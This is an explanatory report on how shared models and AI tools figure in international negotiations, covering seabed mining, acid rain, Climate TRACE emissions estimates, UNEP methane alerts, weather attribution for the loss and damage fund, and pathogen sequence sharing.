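In the late 1970s, delegates to the Law of the Sea conference were arguing over what companies should pay to mine metals from the deep seabed. India, speaking for developing countries, wanted an advance fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. *Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher and William Ury, describes how a model of mining costs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) changed both positions. The model indicated that such a large payment, years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible, but that companies could afford a smaller fee. The second finding surprised American officials who had relied on the mining companies for their information.

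The model could help because both sides wanted mining to happen but were wrong about a fact that affected whether it would. The agreement was still vulnerable to domestic politics. Ronald Reagan's administration took office before the conference finished and refused to sign the 1982 convention, largely because of the seabed mining rules.

European governments used a model called RAINS in their negotiations on acid rain. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, built it to calculate where each country's sulphur pollution landed, how much acid the soil and lakes there could absorb, and what further cuts would cost. A 1985 treaty had required every member to cut sulphur by 30%. For its 1994 successor, negotiators used RAINS to look for the cheapest way to close 60% of the gap between the acid falling on ecosystems and the amount they could tolerate.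 This gave each country a different target.

Governments treated these targets as a starting point for bargaining, but they were now arguing about departures from a common calculation. Britain, for example, accepted an 80% cut but was given until 2010 to make it. RAINS was easier to trust because the institute had members from both sides of the Cold War, governments supplied and checked the data about their own countries, and researchers compared the results with those of other models. Nobody can know what the 1994 treaty would have looked like without RAINS.

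### Could AI models do the same?

In the October 2026 climate study, a neural network that imitates an existing climate model made training the learning agents more than 100 times faster. The agents need this speed because they run the model millions of times, but the original is fast enough for a delegate, at about 0.4 seconds per run. AI would help diplomats more by imitating models that need a supercomputer, so that a small country could see overnight how a proposal would affect its rainfall or harvests.

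Such an imitation is reliable only for situations like those in its training data. The researchers trained the climate network on 20,000 emission paths that varied around one standard scenario, so its estimates could be badly wrong for a proposal with much faster cuts. Negotiators could explore ideas with the fast version and then run the original model on the few proposals they take seriously. Governments could also inspect the original, since its equations are much easier to check than a neural network.

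Epidemic models are harder to share than models of sulphur pollution. Forecasts do not affect how sulphur drifts and falls, but people who hear a frightening forecast of an epidemic stay at home, which changes its course. Negotiators also have to write pandemic rules before anyone knows how the next virus will spread. A shared model could not forecast the next pandemic, but it could simulate many hypothetical viruses to compare ways of distributing vaccines and show which countries each rule would leave exposed.

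Countries that agree on a model are still tempted to free ride. *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (2022) proposes that regions accept RICE as their common model, share their plans and revise them over several rounds until no region can gain by changing its plan alone. In the example of ten countries that share an atmosphere, this procedure would end with no country cutting emissions.

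If rival governments trust different models, each may also have a reason to prefer the one that lowers its share of the cost. Suppose countries A and B split a cost of 10 in proportion to how much each benefits. In A's model, they benefit equally, so each should pay 5. In B's model, B receives only a quarter of the benefit and should pay 2.5. If they average the two models, B pays 3.75. Each country can therefore save money by building a model that understates its own benefits, and faster AI tools would make such models cheaper to produce.

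A jointly run model with public data, like RAINS, makes this harder. The United States and China would find it difficult to organise one, because each would worry about the other's influence over the software.

Governments can sometimes avoid choosing between forecasts by agreeing to payments that depend on the outcome. The 1982 rules for seabed mining required companies to pay a larger share of their profits when a mine earned a higher return, so delegates did not have to agree beforehand on how profitable mining would be. Countries could tie payments for pandemic relief to the number of confirmed cases, although a government might then have a reason to misreport them. This works less well for climate change, because countries might have to wait decades to learn whose model was right.

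## AI emissions tracking in use under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement relies on countries to report their own emissions. Outside groups now use satellites and machine learning to make independent estimates, which are public and often more recent than the official ones. These groups have become good at finding large methane leaks, but they are much worse at estimating a country's total emissions, which most climate pledges are about.

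### Direct detection and indirect estimates

Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light. A spectrometer on a satellite measures how much of that light is missing from sunlight reflected off the ground, and software converts the shortfall into an amount of methane. Machine-learning models then search the resulting maps for plumes.

Analysts need the wind speed to calculate an emission rate from a plume. Suppose a plume contains 2 tonnes of methane and is 4 kilometres long, and the wind blows at 4 metres per second. The gas takes 1,000 seconds to travel the length of the plume, so the source emits 2 tonnes every 1,000 seconds, or 7.2 tonnes an hour. If the wind estimate is 25% too high, the calculated rate is too. The annual total is far less certain, because the satellite image captures only one moment. At that rate, a continuous leak would release about 63,000 tonnes in a year,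 while one active a tenth of the time would release about 6,300.

Carbon dioxide is harder to detect directly because the air already contains so much of it that most individual sources barely stand out. Analysts usually estimate a facility's activity instead and multiply it by the typical emissions per unit of activity.

A 1,000 MW coal plant running at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year would generate 8.76 million MWh. If a model estimates from satellite images that the plant ran at 62% of capacity, its estimated output is about 5.43 million MWh. At 0.95 tonnes of CO₂ per MWh, its estimated emissions are about 5.2 million tonnes. An error of 8 percentage points in the utilisation changes that estimate by about 0.67 million tonnes, or 13%. The 0.95 may also be wrong, since it depends on the plant's coal and efficiency, which satellite images don't show.

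### What Climate TRACE measures and what it assumes

The most ambitious tracker is Climate TRACE, a coalition of non-profits, universities and technology companies that former US Vice President Al Gore helped found. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines existing data with its own estimates. Its monthly figures for individual facilities cover 74% of human emissions and appear about two months after the emissions occur.

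Climate TRACE uses satellite images to estimate the output of power plants whose cooling towers or chimney scrubbers release visible water vapour. Its models were trained on metered generation in the United States, Europe and Australia. Only 4% of the world's plants have such structures, but these plants produce about 43% of the CO₂ from burning fuel for electricity. For plants without a visible signal, Climate TRACE estimates output by multiplying capacity by the average utilisation for that fuel in that country.

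Two identical coal plants in one country could therefore receive the same estimate even if one ran all year and the other closed for repairs. These errors partly cancel out in the national total if the average is right. But if the average comes from false official statistics, the national total will be wrong too.

Other sectors rest on a similar mixture of observation and assumption:

| Source of emissions | How Climate TRACE estimates activity | What it can check against |
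|---|---|---|
| Power plants | Vapour plumes, or average utilisation | Measured emissions in the US, Europe, Australia and India |
| Road traffic | Machine-learning models | US roadside traffic counters |
| Cattle farms | Reported herds, the farm's area in satellite images, or a national average | Reported herd sizes, where they exist |
| Fertiliser use | Reported data | Other datasets |
| Textile and food factories | National economic output, divided among the factories | Another global database |

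Electricity is the best-measured large sector, because researchers can check the estimates against meters at many plants. Lancellotti and colleagues still report an average error of 1.25 million tonnes a year per plant across 7,163 plants, almost twice the error in the coal example. Rice fields and dairy farms emit too little for some satellites to detect. Railways and fluorinated gases have only national estimates, according to Climate TRACE's *About the Coalition*, although the database now lists 901 million individual assets.

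Peer-reviewed methods were used to estimate about 80% of the emissions in the database. The share is 99% for power but 37% for manufacturing and 41% for waste. Peer review is a weak guide to accuracy, since reviewers can approve a reasonable method that still relies on averages for most plants.

Climate TRACE can expose emissions that a government left out of its reports, but a match between its total and the government's does not always independently confirm the government's figure. If the emissions of the facilities in a sector add up to less than a national figure from another dataset, Climate TRACE adopts the national figure and spreads the difference across the map. Some of those national figures come from governments' own reports to the UN.

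Climate TRACE (2026) estimated that global emissions, excluding land use, reached a record 60.63 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent in 2025, 0.5% more than in 2024. (The unit converts other gases to the amount of CO₂ that would cause the same warming.) Climate TRACE's August release (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 29.7 billion tonnes for the first half of 2026, up 0.2%.

Growth rates can be more reliable than totals, because an error that recurs every year mostly cancels out. But Climate TRACE fills some gaps in recent months by repeating the figure for the same month a year earlier, which pulls estimated growth towards zero. This may partly explain why in June 2026 it showed no change from the previous June in agriculture, fluorinated gases or mineral extraction. Climate TRACE also revises old figures as its methods improve, so a government accused of missing its target by 1% could fairly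 ask to wait for the next version.

### A dispute over American data

Kevin Gurney's laboratory at Northern Arizona University runs a rival database called Vulcan, which covers the United States in detail. The laboratory compared American power plants in the two databases and found that Climate TRACE's estimates were on average 50% lower. Vulcan's uncertainty was about 15%. The large differences were at the 96% of plants where Climate TRACE had not used AI, according to Northern Arizona University's *NAU scientist raises questions about Al Gore-founded global climate pollution database*.

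A second comparison found that Climate TRACE underestimated vehicle emissions in American cities by an average of 70%. According to Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE*, Gurney concluded that Climate TRACE significantly underestimates more than half of the fossil-fuel CO₂ from American cities. Climate TRACE (2026) replied that the comparison used data from a two-month period when its city figures contained a bug, and that the bug did not affect its other road data.

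That reply may answer the road study, but it does not address the power plant study. However, averaging percentage errors gives a small plant as much weight as a large one, so the error in the national total could be well below 50%. Gurney's team could find the discrepancies because the United States has unusually good ground data. In a country with few meters, errors of this size might go unnoticed for years.

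### Methane alerts

UNEP runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which tells governments and companies about large leaks. It uses data from more than 30 satellite instruments and has analysed over 1.3 million observations since 2023. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI flagged 80–85% of the confirmed plumes before experts looked at them, and it lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data. An analyst checks every detection before UNEP sends an alert, which should remove most of the false alarms that an automatic search for rare events produces.

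Few recipients of UNEP's alerts reply. OGN reported that the response rate rose from 1% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, but it had reached only 13% by June 2026. By then, UNEP (2026) had counted more than 5,000 alerts in 33 countries. UNEP wants a rate of 80% by 2030, which ten countries have already reached. According to New Energy World, the rate is the share of leaking sources over the previous twelve months about which UNEP has received a reply. It does not measure repairs, because an operator may reply without fixing the leak or fix it without replying.

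The number of leaks that stopped after an alert rose from 25 in October 2025 to 46 across 13 countries by November 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades. Baker notes in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that three of the sources that stopped in 2026 were in Turkmenistan. Operators would have repaired some of these leaks without an alert, but this is unlikely for the Algerian leak because they had neglected it for decades.

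By mid-2026 UNEP had counted 41 methane sources that had been stopped, which had released an estimated 1.2 million tonnes since early 2023. Climate TRACE estimates that the world emits about 413 million tonnes of methane a year, so these sources accounted for less than 0.1% of the total over that period. UNEP compares the benefit of stopping them to taking almost 24 million cars off the road for a year. That comparison appears to use methane's warming effect over 20 years, which is about 80 times that of the same mass of CO₂. Over a century the ratio is about 28, which would make the equivalent roughly 8 million cars.

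Methane leaks should be among the easiest emissions to stop. Many repairs cost little or nothing and the gas is valuable, so an operator often has a reason to fix a leak even if no other country acts. If reports of nearly nine in ten leaking sources still get no reply, outside estimates of emissions from coal power or cattle, where cuts cost much more, will probably have even less effect by themselves.

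The equipment can also fail. MethaneSAT, a satellite that the Environmental Defense Fund launched in March 2024, lost power and contact in June 2025. The alerts continued because UNEP draws on many other instruments. But MethaneSAT specialised in measuring emissions across whole oil and gas fields, including many small leaks that add up, and checking a national inventory requires such measurements. In October 2026 the UN considered methane measurements inadequate for more than half of the world's oil and gas production, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026). EcoPortal's *Ember pide a la COP31 reducir la brecha de medición de metano* (2026) reported that the energy think tank Ember then urged COP31 to close the gap with satellites.

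### What countries must report

Under the enhanced transparency framework, each party files a biennial transparency report covering its greenhouse gas inventory, its progress towards its pledge, and the policies behind that progress. Rich countries also report the support they give, and developing countries can report the support they need and have received. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, and the second are due on 31 December 2026. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* explains that the least developed countries and small island states may decide for themselves what to submit and when.

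National inventories use the same basic formula as Climate TRACE, activity multiplied by emissions per unit of activity. Governments take their activity data from fuel sales, farm surveys and company returns, so their figures are usually better than Climate TRACE's in countries with good statistics. In countries with poor statistics, the government's figures may also be guesses.

By the COP30 summit in November 2025, 109 countries, which together produced about 75% of global emissions in 2020, had filed reports, according to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*. Transparency Partnership's *Transparency Outlook* later counted 130 reports, 88 of them from developing countries. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reported that, in July 2026, 105 parties had met all their mandatory reporting duties and 14 had not. Colombia became the first country to file a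 second report in August 2026. The United States has left the agreement and no longer has to file.

After a country submits a report, a team of international experts reviews it, and other governments can then question the country in an open session. More than 300 experts took part in the 50 reviews completed in 2024 and 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026). The UNFCCC expected that 108 parties would still be waiting for a session on their first reports after November 2026, a month before the second reports were due.

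The work is a burden for poorer governments. According to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), many told the UN that they depend on a few trained staff and on foreign consultants. When an official leaves, their knowledge is often lost. Some governments use automated tools to collect and process data, and an outside estimate could give a small ministry a starting point. However, Climate TRACE is likely to rely most heavily on averages in the countries where official data are scarce.

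### Whether outside estimates count

Expert reviewers work mainly from a country's submission. They check whether it follows the reporting rules and suggest improvements, but they are not allowed to judge whether the country's target or policies are adequate. An outside estimate can prompt a question or help a government check its work, but it does not replace the national figure, and a country that disagrees with the estimate can keep its own figure.

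The global stocktake, which assesses progress under the agreement every five years, is more open because groups outside government can submit evidence, which could include satellite estimates. But it assesses all countries together, so it can find that the world is emitting too much without finding that any particular country has misreported.

Climate TRACE's estimates have contradicted companies' disclosures more clearly than governments' reports. Lancellotti and colleagues cite research in which its estimates were more than three times what several companies had disclosed, especially in the energy sector. Some governments have reported little that the estimates could contradict. According to Lancellotti and colleagues, Iran and Algeria last submitted a UN inventory in 2000, and Qatar in 2007. Outside estimates are most useful where governments report so little, but they are also hardest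 to check there.

The best examples of outside measurements changing official behaviour come from older methods. Britain compares its emissions inventory with air samples, and it revised its figures for the refrigerant HFC-134a after the samples implied lower emissions than it had reported. This was a technical correction by a government that had paid for the measurements and had no reason to hide the result.

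In a more contentious case, scientists reported in 2018 that global emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although countries had declared almost no production. The Montreal Protocol had banned the chemical, which destroys ozone. Air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell sharply.

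This is strong evidence that independent monitoring can help restore compliance, but the case was easier than most climate disputes. Production was supposed to be zero, so any large new source was a violation. The producers were breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty, which allowed Beijing to punish them without admitting that it had cheated. The Montreal Protocol also had trade measures behind it. If a satellite estimate showed that a country emitted 4% more CO₂ than it reported, none of these advantages would apply, and the difference might be within the margin of error.

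### Does transparency raise effort?

Supporters of the framework argue that a government will try harder if voters, investors and other governments can see what it is doing. Reporting may also help a government that already wants to act. Many countries told the UNFCCC that preparing their reports improved coordination between ministries and made it easier to track their pledges. This is plausible, but the countries were describing their own progress to the body that runs the system, and better coordination does not necessarily lower emissions.

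In 2025 the Paris Agreement's compliance committee opened 208 cases over late pledges and reports and wrote to the governments concerned. Between October 2025 and the committee's meeting in March 2026, governments submitted 75 new pledges and 13 overdue mandatory reports. The letters may well have helped, but COP30 took place in the same months and also put governments under pressure to publish pledges. Any success the committee had was in getting governments to submit documents. It describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and 45 parties had still not submitted new pledges in July 2026.

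AI can make cheating easier to detect, but a country caught cheating under the Paris Agreement has little to lose except its reputation. Even perfect detection would do little to deter a government that does not care about its reputation abroad.

Better tracking could make pledges weaker, because governments choose their own targets. A government that hopes to cut emissions by 40% but is confident of only 25% might pledge 40% if nobody can measure the result well, but 25% is safer if everyone will see a failure. The simulated countries in Moll-Elsborg and colleagues' study behaved similarly when penalties were high. Losing the more ambitious pledge matters if it would have helped the government's climate ministry win arguments at home, but not if the government would have ignored it.

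Some governments also object to the monitoring itself. The Paris Agreement requires the transparency framework to be "non-intrusive" and "respectful of national sovereignty", which reflects many countries' reluctance to accept international inspection. Climate TRACE's *Filling the Post-Paris Gap* (2021) quotes India's complaint that preparing inventories is expensive and its warning that real action must not suffer "from an over-emphasis on reporting". Satellites reduce the cost of reporting, but they don't resolve the objection to intrusion because they collect data without a country's permission. A developing country might reasonably wonder why a coalition based largely in rich countries should publish estimates for its factories, particularly if the models were trained on American and European factories.

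Outside data may have more influence through trade than through the Paris Agreement. Companies can already use Climate TRACE's estimates for individual factories on Altana, a platform for managing supply chains, and a climate club could use similar data to set tariffs on imports. The owner of a steel mill could then lower its tariff by cutting emissions, provided the estimate came from satellite observations of that mill. An estimate based on a national average would result in the same tariff for clean and dirty mills.

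## AI-assisted weather attribution in loss and damage negotiations

Loss and damage is harm from climate change that countries do not avoid by cutting emissions or adapting, and governments have argued for decades over who should pay for it. Emissions data can show who released greenhouse gases, but a country that wants money after a flood also has to argue that those gases contributed to the flood. Event attribution gives claimants evidence by estimating how much climate change altered the likelihood or strength of a particular weather event. Machine learning could make this evidence faster and cheaper to produce, but so far the money on offer has depended much more on what rich countries are willing to give than on this evidence.

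### From a heatwave to a number

Researchers first define the event by choosing a region, a period and a measure, such as the average temperature over five days. They estimate how often an event at least that severe happens in today's climate, and how often it would have happened in the cooler climate of 1850–1900. Weather records are too short for researchers to count such rare events directly, so they fit a statistical curve to the records and let it shift with the global temperature. They usually repeat the calculation with climate models and combine the results.

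Suppose warming has turned a 1-in-200-year heatwave into a 1-in-20-year one. Its yearly probability has risen from 0.005 to 0.05, so it is ten times as likely. The attributable fraction is 1 − 0.005/0.05, or 0.9. Over 200 years, today's climate would produce about ten heatwaves at least this bad and the pre-warming climate about one, so warming accounts for nine in ten of them.

An attributable fraction of 0.9 does not mean emissions caused 90% of the damage from any one heatwave. Suppose a heatwave reached 40°C and caused $100 million in damage. Without warming, the region might have had a 38.5°C heatwave that caused $70 million in damage, so warming added $30 million. But if the power grid fails at 39°C, the cooler heatwave might have caused only $5 million in damage, so warming added $95 million. The attributable fraction is 0.9 in both cases. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for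 climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) cautions against using the fraction to measure harm, because harm often depends on an event's intensity rather than its probability.

The results also vary with the data. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied the American part of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Using one weather dataset, they estimated that warming had made it 4.4°C hotter, but adding other datasets and climate models lowered the estimate to 3.1°C, with a range of 1.4–5.1°C. They also estimated that warming made the heatwave more than 10,000 times as likely, with a lower bound of seven times. The attributable fraction shows little of this uncertainty, because it only rises from 0.86 at the lower bound to almost 1 at the central estimate.

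### Where machine learning helps

Estimating the likelihood of a rare event requires a great deal of simulated weather. A simulation of 100 years has a 61% chance of containing no 1-in-200-year heatwave, while 10,000 years should contain about 50. Conventional models need supercomputers to produce that much. AI weather models, which are trained on past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes from one moment to the next, can generate very large ensembles (sets of simulations with slightly different starting points) with a small fraction of the computing power.

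AI models could speed up forecast-based attribution. Researchers take the forecast of a real storm, cool the ocean and air at the start to remove the effect of warming, and run the forecast again. The difference between the two runs estimates what warming added to that storm. Storyline attribution similarly takes the weather pattern behind an event as given and estimates how much worse warming made the result. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (2026) applies machine learning to this approach.

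Machine learning is also useful for downscaling, which turns a climate model's coarse output into local estimates. Local estimates matter when a claim concerns one valley, because a single grid square in the model can cover a whole mountain range.

Language models can extract dates, deaths and losses from news stories and official reports in many languages, which simpler software struggles to do. When Quilcaille and colleagues matched place names in a disaster database to maps, their program confused the state of Ohio with counties called Ohio in Kentucky and West Virginia, and they had to prepare lists of known errors. A language model would probably avoid that mistake, but it might count the same deaths twice if two articles described one disaster differently.

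### Weather the models have never seen

An AI weather model learns mostly from recent decades, but attribution requires it to simulate a preindustrial climate, and often an event more extreme than any in its training data. In 2025, researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere retrained one such model without any hurricanes above Category 2. The retrained model could not forecast Category 5 hurricanes, predicting much weaker storms instead. It did better when its training data included strong storms from a different ocean.

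Errors of this kind matter most when they differ between the two climates. If a model missed half of the extreme heatwaves in both, the ratio in the earlier example would still be ten. If it missed half of today's heatwaves but none in the other climate, the ratio would fall to five.

Accurate predictions of past events do not guarantee accurate attribution. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) examines this problem using wildfires that grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day. It compares attribution estimates from competing models trained on historical data and applied to conditions from simulated climates. Two models that predict past fires equally well can still disagree about fires in a cooler world, and data on past fires cannot show which is right. The paper describes the validity of machine learning for attribution as unclear.

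Poor weather records are a problem for every method. On 26 August 2026, rock and ice collapsed from a mountain near Nepal's border with China and set off a flood that killed more than 1,400 people and left thousands missing. According to AFP, a temperature analysis by Rohde, of the research group Berkeley Earth, used 14 high-altitude weather stations between 9 and 140 kilometres from the collapse. It also used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which a computer model fills the gaps between observations. Most leading AI weather models train on ERA5, so where stations are sparse, their training data consists partly of another model's estimates.

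World Weather Attribution, a research group that studies disasters soon after they happen, published *Rapid Warming in the Himalaya Exacerbates Geohazard Cascades Beyond Adaptation Limits* on 17 September. The analysis called climate change a "likely contributing factor" (Heath, 2026, *Climate change a 'likely contributing factor' in deadly Nepal floods*). Warming had thinned glaciers and thawed frozen ground that helped hold the rock in place. But avalanches of this size happen only about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, so there are too few past cases to calculate a reliable ratio like the one for heatwaves. Simulating more weather would not provide proof that meltwater or thawing had significantly weakened the rock near the fracture, which Rohde said would be a "smoking gun".

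### Tracing heat to fossil-fuel producers

The two 2025 papers also traced harm to individual producers of coal, oil, gas and cement. Both relied on small climate models rather than AI weather models. These small models run fast enough to simulate the past climate many times, leaving out one producer's emissions each time.

Quilcaille and colleagues examined 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and 180 fossil fuel and cement producers, whose products account for 57% of human CO₂ emissions since 1850. They calculated how much each producer had raised the global temperature, then used the statistical link between global temperature and each heatwave to estimate each producer's effect on that heatwave. Warming had made every heatwave hotter and more likely, and the producers together accounted for about half of the added heat.

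Some of the results for single producers sound stronger than they are. Emissions linked to Saudi Aramco made 51 heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely, but made the 213 heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average, according to Carbon Brief. Both can be true because many of these heatwaves were nearly impossible before global warming. For example, an event that goes from once in a billion years to once in 100,000 years becomes 10,000 times as likely but is still extremely rare. Scientific American noted that many of the estimates for single producers are very uncertain, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare.

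Callahan and Mankin then estimated economic losses. They simulated global temperature with and without each company's emissions, converted the difference into changes in the five hottest days of the year in each region, and applied a formula for how such heat affects economic growth. They estimated that emissions from 111 producers cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12–49 trillion. Chevron's share was $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79–3.57 trillion.

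Estimates for single events are much less certain, as their figures for Chevron show:

| Heatwave | Losses linked to Chevron | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1998 | $1.9 billion | $0.31–4.68 billion |
| France, 2003 | $3.0 billion | $0.05–7.05 billion |
| Russia, 2010 | $2.8 billion | a gain of $0.99 billion to a loss of $7.69 billion |
| United States, 2012 | $28.8 billion | $4–61 billion |

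A court hearing a claim about the Russian heatwave could not rule out the possibility that Chevron's emissions caused no economic harm there. The formula also describes how regions respond on average, so it may be inaccurate for a particular claimant.

Other choices, such as the year from which to count emissions, are not scientific. For a company responsible for 5% of global emissions, the losses come to $4.2 trillion if the count starts in 1850 and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, when scientists were reaching a consensus on climate change. Both papers assign a producer the emissions from fuel that its customers burned, so the same tonne of CO₂ could appear in one claim against an oil company and another against the country where drivers burned the petrol. Callahan and Mankin also leave out the economic benefits of fossil fuels, which they acknowledge have been immense.

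### What the fund pays for

Governments agreed in 2022 to create the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage and have since pledged $822 million to it (Carbon Brief, 2026, *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs*). The start-up phase has $250 million for grants of $5–20 million each, and at least half must go to small island states and the least developed countries, according to the UNFCCC. By the end of June 2026, the fund had 176 requests totaling $2.8 billion, about eleven times the start-up money. The board postponed its first regular approvals until 15–18 December (Hong, 2026, *Loss and Damage Fund Board meeting reveals friction over World Bank role*).

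Nepal wrote to the fund five days after the flood, well before World Weather Attribution published anything. It asked for $20 million, the most the fund allows for one project. On 22 October the board provisionally set aside that amount plus $1.6 million for administration. *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (Arasu, 2026) called this the fund's first payout, but *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (CNA, 2026) noted that the money still needed final approval.

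Attribution does not appear to be a formal condition for a grant. The criteria Hong reports for choosing the first projects include a diversity of approaches and recipient organisations, but not how much warming contributed to a disaster. Attribution did not determine the size of Nepal's award either, since Nepal had asked for the maximum.

Nepal's supporters have used weather attribution in argument, however. Sceptics blamed the flood on geology and on building in a dangerous valley. *Not the best climate for climate finance* (Awale) reports that Manjeet Dhakal, who advises the least developed countries' negotiating group, answered them by citing World Weather Attribution. Dhakal had also co-written *Climate-induced loss and damage in Nepal* (Dhakal, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which was published sixteen days before the flood and includes an attribution analysis and a study of the country's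 readiness for international support.

The shortage of money matters far more than any shortage of evidence. Nepal used satellite images, drone surveys and ministry data to estimate its reconstruction needs at about $4.78 billion. The official in charge said the final figure could differ by 20–30% (Chhetri, 2026, *Nepal needs its own evidence for post-flood climate justice*). That margin of error alone is roughly 50 to 70 times the grant, so AI could make the damage estimate much more precise without affecting what Nepal receives.

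At COP31 in November, developing countries tried to make payments faster. A draft asked the board to consider "indicators and triggers" that would release money soon after a disaster. The chairs removed the passage after governments could not agree on it (Hong, 2026, *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*). The European Union objected to "micro-managing" the board. A trigger based on measured rainfall or wind speed could release money within days, without attribution. If the trigger also required proof that warming had contributed, AI could shorten the wait, but a disaster like Nepal's might never qualify.

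The other main dispute at COP31 was over who must pay. The least developed countries wanted the text to call on rich countries for new grants, but the final version did not mention adequate and predictable funding. Better attribution would probably not have changed this. Callahan and Mankin found that extreme heat does much more economic damage in the tropics than in Europe and the United States, so a rich country that pays for losses abroad gets little direct benefit.

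### Aid or compensation

Under the 2023 decision that set up the loss and damage fund, its money does not involve liability or compensation. Many claimants see it differently, and Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a campaign statement, calls such money climate reparations. The United States and some other countries have long blocked moves that might make them liable.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice strengthened the claimants' position by advising that states which fail to prevent climate harm may have to pay compensation, according to Gizmodo's summary. The opinion is not binding, and a claimant must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between a state's wrongful act and the injury. Event attribution can help show that climate change contributed to a disaster, and Callahan and Mankin's method could link the losses to a country's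 emissions instead of a company's, but neither can establish that the emissions were unlawful.

National courts have been cautious too. In May 2025 a German high court ruled that major emitters can be liable for climate impacts, but it dismissed a Peruvian farmer's case because the flood risk to his house was too small. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that month that no climate lawsuit anywhere had yet led to liability damages.

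Callahan and Mankin argue that science is no longer an obstacle to hearing claims for climate damage. That seems right for long-term losses from heat, but too optimistic for a single flood or landslide. Chhetri makes a more practical argument that Nepal needs its own researchers and data to press claims in a system reluctant to pay them.

Stronger evidence could also make donors more defensive. Callahan and Mankin's $28 trillion estimate is about 34,000 times what governments have pledged to the fund. A government that fears claims on that scale has good reason to insist that every payment is voluntary. Some board members reportedly said in October that Nepal's grant should not set a precedent. But rich countries resisted liability long before researchers could trace a heatwave to an oil company's emissions, so attribution is probably not the main reason.

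Relying on attribution could disadvantage countries with little data. Of the 226 heatwaves in the disaster database that Quilcaille and colleagues used, only nine were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, although these regions also suffer from extreme heat. Language models could recover some missing disasters from local newspapers, but not temperatures that nobody measured or deaths that nobody recorded as heat-related. The fund has received requests for eleven times its start-up money, so its board may be tempted to use attribution to rank them. Heatwaves in countries with good weather records would then tend to rank above landslides in countries without such records.

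## AI disease surveillance and the dispute over genetic sequence data

Poor countries that ask for climate compensation have little to withhold if rich countries refuse. They have more leverage in pandemic talks, because nobody can develop a vaccine for a new virus without a sample of it or its genetic sequence. Under WHO's planned system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), countries would share samples and sequences in return for access to the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. AI makes outbreaks harder to hide and sequences more valuable, but it also makes it harder to show which sequences a company has used.

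### Why governments hesitate to report

In early 2007 Indonesia, which had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending virus samples to WHO's laboratory network. An Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it would be unable to afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework under which companies that receive pandemic flu samples sign contracts promising vaccines, money or other benefits.

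That framework covers only influenza, and its contracts depend on a company receiving physical material, but companies can now often work from a sequence alone. *Pathogen Sharing* (Fletcher, 2023) reports that the first COVID-19 vaccines went into production 66 days after a Chinese scientist put the virus's sequence online.

Reporting a new variant can also harm the country that reports it, as happened to South Africa with Omicron. South Africa told WHO about the variant on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the United States and many European countries restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in a sample from 19 November, so it had reached Europe before the announcement. South African officials complained that other countries were punishing South Africa for having good laboratories and using them.

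A country has more reason to report an outbreak when outsiders are more likely to detect it and when reporting brings more help. Suppose travel bans would make a country lose 10 units and foreign help is worth 2, so reporting means a loss of 8. If the country stays silent, it loses nothing unless outsiders find out, in which case it suffers the same bans, gets no help and loses another 2 in trust, for a total of 12. Silence then has the smaller expected loss unless the chance of discovery is above about 67%. If guaranteed vaccines raised the value of the help to 5, reporting would mean a loss of only 5, and the chance of discovery would only have to be above about 42% for reporting to be the better choice.

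An AI system that raised the chance of discovery from 40% to 50% would therefore change nothing without the guarantee, but would tip the decision with it. (The example leaves out the harm that an unchecked outbreak does at home, which is often the best reason to report.)

### Outbreaks that outsiders can detect

The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, already let WHO act on unofficial reports. When WHO asks a government about one, the government must reply within 24 hours. AI makes such reports much easier to find. Language models can pick out a cluster of unexplained fevers from local news in dozens of languages, and other programs can spot an unfamiliar virus among the genetic fragments in sewage. A country can also sequence wastewater from arriving aircraft to learn something about infections abroad without the other government's consent, much as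 it can use satellites to find missile bases.

Automated surveillance can detect an outbreak without giving other countries access to the virus or its genetic sequence. Automated systems flagged reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 and 31 December 2019, but scientists abroad could not start designing vaccines until the sequence appeared online about eleven days later, although Chinese laboratories had it sooner. A government can withhold what manufacturers need even when its outbreak is publicly known, as Indonesia did with bird flu.

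Who gets the alert first also matters. A health ministry that gets it first can investigate and make its own announcement, but if a foreign company alerts others first, the ministry may look dishonest even if it did not know about the outbreak.

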